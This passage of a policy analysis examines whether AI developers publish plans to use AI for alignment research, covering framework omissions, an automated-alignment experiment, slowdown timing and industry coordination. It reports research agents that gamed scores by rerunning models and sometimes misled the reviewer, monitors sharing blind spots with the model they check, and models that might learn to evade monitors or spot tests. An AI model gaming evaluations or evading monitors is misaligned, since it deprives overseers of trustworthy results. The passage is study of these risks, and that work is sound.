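The law may discourage developers from adding plans for AI-assisted alignment. A company in California must comply with the framework it publishes. If its framework promised that AI would align its next model by a certain date, and the research failed, the company might face legal trouble as well as embarrassment. The same promise in a blog post would carry less risk. xAI's record is mixed evidence for this idea. It dropped its numerical limit on lying, but it had kept the limit in the version it wrote with the California law in mind.

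The law cannot explain why companies under the same rules publish such different amounts, though. OpenAI and Anthropic must also comply with California's law, and both have published far more about using AI for alignment than Meta or xAI has. These laws also cannot explain Amazon's framework, which dates from early 2025. Mistral has not published a strategy, even though it is subject to European regulation, which the institute considers among the strongest in the world.

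The institute found no binding national or local rule in China relevant to existential safety, and no applicable voluntary technical standard or draft. It found only speeches by leaders and policy guidance, such as the instruction in the second AI Safety Governance Framework to keep AI under human control. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have also signed Chinese safety commitments, which include responding to incidents and being more open about models, but one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic". A company that leaves alignment to the state will therefore have very little to follow, at least until China finishes its mandatory standard for AI agents.

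### The leaders may doubt the risk

Leaders' beliefs alone do not determine what companies publish, since the most worried leaders do not always run the companies with the most detailed plans. Musk has warned about AI for years, yet the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. Of the nine Meta papers that the institute counted, six appeared while LeCun was chief AI scientist (five in 2024 and one in 2025), and three appeared in the first five months of 2026, after he had left. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but they show that his doubts did not stop others at the company from doing safety research.

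Mistral fits the explanation better. The institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them, and the company has no framework and no safety papers in the count. xAI's description of loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative" also fits, though it is hard to reconcile with Musk's statements.

Public statements are also a poor guide to what leaders believe. The institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring messages that did not match their companies' commercial behaviour or their positions on legislation. Executives who think the danger is exaggerated might still talk about it to please regulators, while others might be frightened but keep quiet because their company is raising money.

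A better-supported version of this explanation is that leaders accept that advanced AI is dangerous but don't expect alignment research to be the main protection. Zuckerberg wants a balance of power between many agents, Nadella wants strong containment, and Suleyman wants systems that work in limited fields with limited autonomy. A company with these views would publish a lot about dangers, tests and controls but little about who will solve alignment, which is roughly what Meta and Microsoft do.

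One of the institute's reviewers also doubted that alignment should be the primary safety strategy. The reviewer thought alignment had arguably worked "too well" in some of the worst harms so far, including suicides connected with chatbots, because the models were so eager to agree with their users. This uses "alignment" in a narrow sense. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal person is not aligned in the sense of doing what its developer intends. But the comment shows that someone can take the risks very seriously and still put other protections first.

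### The company may rely on someone else's research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published 114 of the 127 safety papers that the Future of Life Institute counted. Anyone can read these papers, so a company with a small safety budget could reasonably decide to wait for the leaders to find a method and then copy it, as manufacturers often do with each other's published research.

Microsoft and Amazon have closer ties to this work because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. Microsoft's framework gives some evidence that the company leaves part of the problem to OpenAI, since it apparently does not screen the OpenAI models that it only sells. That is a sensible division of testing, but it does not show that Microsoft also expects OpenAI to solve alignment for it.

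Both companies are building their own models, which makes the explanation less convincing. A training method that makes Claude more honest might not do the same for Amazon's Ergo, so Amazon's researchers would have to adapt and retest it. Amazon also funds university research on alignment, which it would have little reason to do if it were simply waiting for Anthropic.

Relying on others would be risky even with close enough commercial ties. The institute found no explicit strategy at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind for ensuring that highly advanced AI stays aligned or under control. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". A company that depended on a partner would share the consequences if the partner's research failed or came too late. Rivals also publish only part of their work, so DeepSeek, for example, cannot use Google DeepMind's unpublished experiments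 on debate.

The explanation for Microsoft and Amazon is so far only inferred from their business ties, because there is no direct evidence. The institute did not assess either company, so it never asked them whether they had a plan. Their agreements with their partners might settle the matter if those agreements cover access to unpublished safety research.

### The plans may be private

Z.ai gave the clearest evidence for this explanation. It told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI controllable but hasn't published it because the field is changing quickly and many solutions are still uncertain.

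Z.ai also described precautions for its own staff's use of its models that the institute had not found in any public document. It logs all model inputs and outputs and keeps the logs for at least 30 days. It analyses all internal use for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by AI to act in the real world. It also monitors the models in real time and automatically edits or regenerates suspicious outputs. These precautions must involve a good deal of automated checking, and quite possibly AI monitors.

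But these answers do not suggest that the private plan depends on AI systems doing the research. When the institute asked about technical safety teams, Z.ai named a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to trick the model. Meta named two teams, one for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment and the other for AI security, and referred to its report on Muse Spark. OpenAI's answer, by contrast, included a project called "Automating Alignment".

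The survey let companies answer that their plan was private. Anthropic chose that answer, although it also linked to a published compliance document, but Meta did not. Meta is therefore somewhat unlikely to have had a substantial secret strategy when it replied in spring 2026, though its staff may have had drafts or ideas that nobody considered a plan. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond to the survey, so they could have detailed plans or none. It was xAI's first failure to respond since the first edition of the Index.

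The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A company has an obvious reason to claim to have a plan that nobody can inspect. The details Z.ai gives about its precautions are more believable than its claim to have a plan, because former employees could contradict those details.

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this work private. Future models will probably learn from whatever developers publish today, so a model could learn to avoid a monitor from a detailed description of it, just as Muse Spark may have learned to recognise public tests. But a company can keep a monitor's workings secret and still disclose that it uses AI monitors, who checks them, and whether it expects AI to find the methods for aligning its later models.

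### What readers can infer from an omission

An omission is stronger evidence that a company has no plan if the company would probably have mentioned one. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company has a plan to use AI for alignment research. If companies with such plans mention them in their frameworks nine times out of ten, finding no mention lowers the chance to about 9 per cent. If they mention them only one time in ten, it lowers the chance only to about 47 per cent.

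For frameworks, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. OpenAI has such a hope but left it out of its framework, and the law gives other companies no reason to disclose more. So Microsoft's omission is weak evidence about its intentions. Amazon's omission, in an older framework that does discuss alignment research, is only somewhat stronger evidence.

The survey question is a much better test because it was directly about plans for the most advanced AI. Meta's reply is good evidence that in spring 2026 it had no separate plan that it considered official. Zuckerberg published his essay on the balance of power in August, so Meta might answer differently today.

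Deleted text deserves more attention than text that was never there, because somebody must have decided to remove it. xAI removed its promise to review risks like oversight evasion before wide internal use. The reason could have been legal, financial or editorial, and xAI may still carry out the reviews. But if it doesn't, its staff and outsiders can no longer point to a published commitment.

The model reports of Meta and xAI describe AI monitors, testers and graders, so these omissions are not evidence that the companies avoid using AI in alignment. Companies mention such tools when they report on a particular model, because the tools affected the results. A plan that depends on future AI systems to do alignment research has no results to report yet, so it becomes public only if leaders choose to announce it.

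## What the silence means for the industry's alignment strategy

A company without a plan for aligning its future models may do little harm if it can adopt someone else's. Some people expect the alignment work of a few leading companies to spread to the rest, while others think one careless company could cancel its benefits. Still others doubt that anyone can safely rely on AI to solve alignment, in which case having no plan might be better than trusting a bad one.

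### Copying, the least prepared developer and unproven methods

Dario Amodei holds a version of the hopeful view. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it tries to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that others compete with it on safety. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he explains one way this works. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

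Amodei is writing about practices in general, but alignment methods have spread too. Most large developers now use some form of learning from human feedback, which Amazon lists in its framework and which grew out of research that OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. It spread partly because it made models more useful as well as better behaved. A method that made models safer but less capable would spread only if customers, recruits or regulators demanded it.

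Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the hiring story in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and likes it, but he rejects the strategy. He argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to superintelligence to set an example, which makes its rivals race harder. He also thinks the standard Anthropic has reached is "woefully inadequate", so rivals who copied it would be badly prepared too.

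In July 2026, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI explained why he had signed an open letter from employees of AI companies. He wrote that competitive pressure rewards whoever is "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. This comes close to the view that safety depends on the least prepared developer. On that view, alignment research at three companies protects people only from those three companies' models. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The victims would not have to be customers of the company that built the agents.

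The incidents of 2026 complicate this argument, because OpenAI has published more than almost anyone about using AI for alignment, yet its agents carried out the year's best-known attack. A badly prepared company whose models are well behind the frontier is less of a threat than a better prepared one at the frontier, but only until it catches up.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, calls the companies' ideas for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous". Even taking these ideas into account, he does not think the field is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and governments to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

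Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that people cannot easily supervise, because flawed human judgement may miss its errors. A company that missed such errors could be worse off than one with no plan, since it would believe it had solved the problem and build the next system on that belief.

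Having no plan is safer only if the company also holds back. Microsoft would meet this condition if it followed Suleyman's rule that people should not build what they cannot align. xAI measures Grok's progress towards contributing to its own training but does not explain how it oversees Grok. If xAI's engineers come to rely on Grok for alignment, they may be using an automated researcher without having worked out how to check it.

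### Anthropic's automated researchers

An experiment from August 2026 is the best public test of whether AI-assisted alignment is worth copying. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. Public benchmarks already measure all ten, so nobody had to judge by eye whether a fix had worked.

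For each fault, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Then five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The agents posted their results to a shared forum so they could build on each other's findings.

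Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, using the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. That mean falls to zero if a method fails to improve even one benchmark, so a method that fixed one kind of jailbreak and ignored the others would have scored zero. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they forbade the agents to train the model on a stronger model's answers. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code for every method and blocked those that broke the rules.

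The agents improved the models on all ten faults. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. The leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In adversarial conversations run with Petri, the best methods beat the untreated models in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each published on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

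This comparison favours the agents because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 that the evaluator had scored. The method with the best of many noisy scores tends to look better than it is. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while the average idea from six human researchers closed 20 per cent. But Anthropic says that Claude's best method performed only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison was not direct. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

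Their other comparison is fairer, and its result is more surprising. The agents started from one of the human ideas in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. Li and colleagues at Meta had found that human direction helped an agent build harder benchmarks, so the value of guidance seems to depend on the task. People may help most on tasks where success is hard to measure, and agents are also hardest to trust on those tasks.

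The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent), none of which were among those Chen and colleagues reported. In most cases the agent reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor and the researcher were also the same model, so they may share some blind spots.

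In an early test of something closer to Anthropic's long-term hope, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution needed only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released.

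That result is impressive, but it depends on Petri measuring the right things. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". If an agent tunes a method against an audit with such a gap, the undetected problem could remain in the next model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a large part of how developers now make models more capable. They also expect some harder faults to appear only during tasks that last days, so each experiment on them would take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment research might then fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

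The forum where the agents share results may also be a weak point. Sharing probably helps, since the agents closed 23.3 per cent of the gap on sycophancy with the forum and 17.1 per cent when Chen and colleagues removed it from one run. But another study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. A developer that copies the set-up might therefore get less aligned solutions.

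### What another developer would need

Another company could reuse parts of this experiment, because Anthropic released the code so that others could "use it to align their own models". Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already released a similar tool in March, an agent that repairs faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help (*A3*, 2026).

Chen and colleagues have already tried AI-assisted alignment on several of these developers' models, because they worked mostly with models that anyone could download. Seven of the ten main experiments used small models from Alibaba, Microsoft or Meta. In a larger test, 12 agents spent a week fixing all ten faults at once in a model from Z.ai, and another 12 did the same for a bigger model from Alibaba. The experiments used copies, so they did not change the models that the companies' customers use.

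The small experiments were cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working the full 48 hours would cost $960 per fault, or $9,600 for all ten. Training 150 candidate methods for half an hour each takes 75 hours on one chip. These figures leave out the monitors and the scoring, but the companies in question could afford the experiments many times over.

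Training and testing a company's best model takes far more computing power than adjusting one with a few billion parameters, and the company would have to do it for dozens of candidate methods. To repeat the Opus 4.8 test, it would also need a version of the model from partway through training, which only xAI has for Grok and only Meta has for Muse Spark. An outsider can adapt a finished open-weight model, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 or Amazon's Ergo, but cannot change how its developer makes the next one.

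The main obstacles for these companies are probably choosing benchmarks and deciding which faults matter, rather than money and access. The agents need benchmarks to improve on, and Chen and colleagues say that people must choose new ones for each model as old ones become too easy. xAI removed its limit on how often Grok may lie, so it no longer has a published target that a borrowed method could help it meet. Meta sets limits for its models' honesty and harmful behaviour, so it is better placed to use such a method.

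The copying argument is therefore strong for faults that somebody can measure, but much weaker for the faults people most fear in more capable systems, because nobody has a proven method for those yet. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind, who signed the same letter as Wolfe, put the difficulty this way: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

### Four months against a year or two

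Copying also takes time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put open-weight models about four months behind the best models in 2026. Amodei has asked for a slowdown that would give companies "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. The four-month lag is between a sixth and a third of that time.

Suppose the leading companies are six months of normal progress away from a critical level, and open-weight developers are ten months away. The leaders agree to spread their remaining progress over 18 months, which gives them the extra year.

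| | Leaders reach the critical level | Open-weight developers reach it | Delay before anyone reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | Month 6 | Month 10 | None |
| Leaders take one extra year, others keep their pace | Month 18 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| Leaders take two extra years, others keep their pace | Month 30 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| Leaders take one extra year, others fall to half speed | Month 18 | Month 20 | 12 months |

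If the others keep their pace, the leaders can gain at most four months by waiting. Waiting would also make it harder for other developers to copy the leaders' alignment methods. When nobody slows down, the leaders have to align a critical model four months before anyone else does, and can publish what they learn. If only the leaders slow down, the open-weight developers build one first and have no tested method to copy.

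The example's most doubtful assumption is that the others would keep their pace. They learn from the leaders' papers and products, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did. The others would have to fall to about 55 per cent of their former speed to give the leaders the full extra year, and to a third to give them two years. Those two figures depend on the starting gap of six months, but the four-month limit does not. The example also assumes that the gap in general ability applies to whichever ability turns out to be critical. Open-weight models may be further behind in automated research, and the leaders may have unreleased models that widen the gap.

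Commentators disagree about how much room there is for a slowdown. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that a slowdown need not cost the West its lead because China is too far behind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. If Epoch's figure is roughly right, Lifland has the stronger argument.

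An American company could also shorten the extra time a slowdown provides. Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown. Musk replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's essay, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he named no policy. If either man's company were two months behind the leaders and kept going, the slowdown would provide two extra months.

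### Where the companies coordinate

By autumn 2026 there were four main arrangements through which developers or their governments might agree on how fast to proceed or share what they learn about alignment.

| Arrangement | Who takes part from these developers | Alignment research | Sharing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Employees of Meta, and a few from Microsoft and Amazon | Not requested | Not requested |
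| White House accord, September 2026 | Meta and xAI | Companies monitor alignment, with no research duty | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
| Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | Safety research in general is among its aims | Members share information about threats and dangerous capabilities |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Governments only | Not part of the announced plan | A channel for AI incidents |

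More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that Wolfe and Dotiwalla supported. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they wanted the ability to brake if necessary and did not ask anyone to stop or pause. The extra time would allow people to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". That could include alignment research, though the signatories do not mention it.

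On the day the letter appeared, 62 of its signatories worked at Meta, compared with 533 at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. The Meta signatories included the chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and the Director of Alignment and Risk, Summer Yue. Meta's framework promises enough people and computing power for Yue's role. But they signed as individuals. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. Microsoft and Amazon each had only one named signatory, and Mowshowitz found xAI "conspicuously missing".

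Four days earlier, Microsoft had led 235 companies, including Amazon, in a different letter defending open-weight models against possible government limits (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Nadella and Musk did endorse a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an international body to help set protocols for new models. Such a body could in principle require developers to explain how they align their models.

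The White House accord is more specific about what companies should do. Meta and xAI signed it on 29 September along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, but Microsoft and Amazon did not (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Signatories are to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee would then check that the controls work, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

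This could be a real change for xAI, because an outside auditor would have to find out what its "scalable model oversight" consists of. But the accord is voluntary and does not establish a common auditor or a single way of testing, so a lenient auditor could accept a weak method. The companies have also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. These meetings would be a natural place to share alignment methods that work, though the companies are not obliged to share any.

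The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, includes the two companies missing from the accord. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. xAI was not among these six companies. In 2025 the forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement helps companies learn what a certain kind of model can do, but it doesn't commit a company that finds a remedy to sharing it.

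Amodei says some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult and need government support. Sharing alignment research should be easier, since companies already publish some of it and an agreement to publish more would not restrict anyone's output.

Chinese developers are largely outside these three arrangements. The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September reaches them only through their government, and its channel for AI incidents would be useful mainly after something had gone wrong. Scientists cooperate more than governments do. For instance, contributors from many countries drew up the research priorities in the Singapore Consensus together.

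Z.ai and Alibaba can download Anthropic's code today and try it on their newest models. But if a fix that worked on small models failed on stronger ones, every developer that had copied it would need to know quickly. None of the four arrangements clearly requires the company that discovers such a failure to tell the others.
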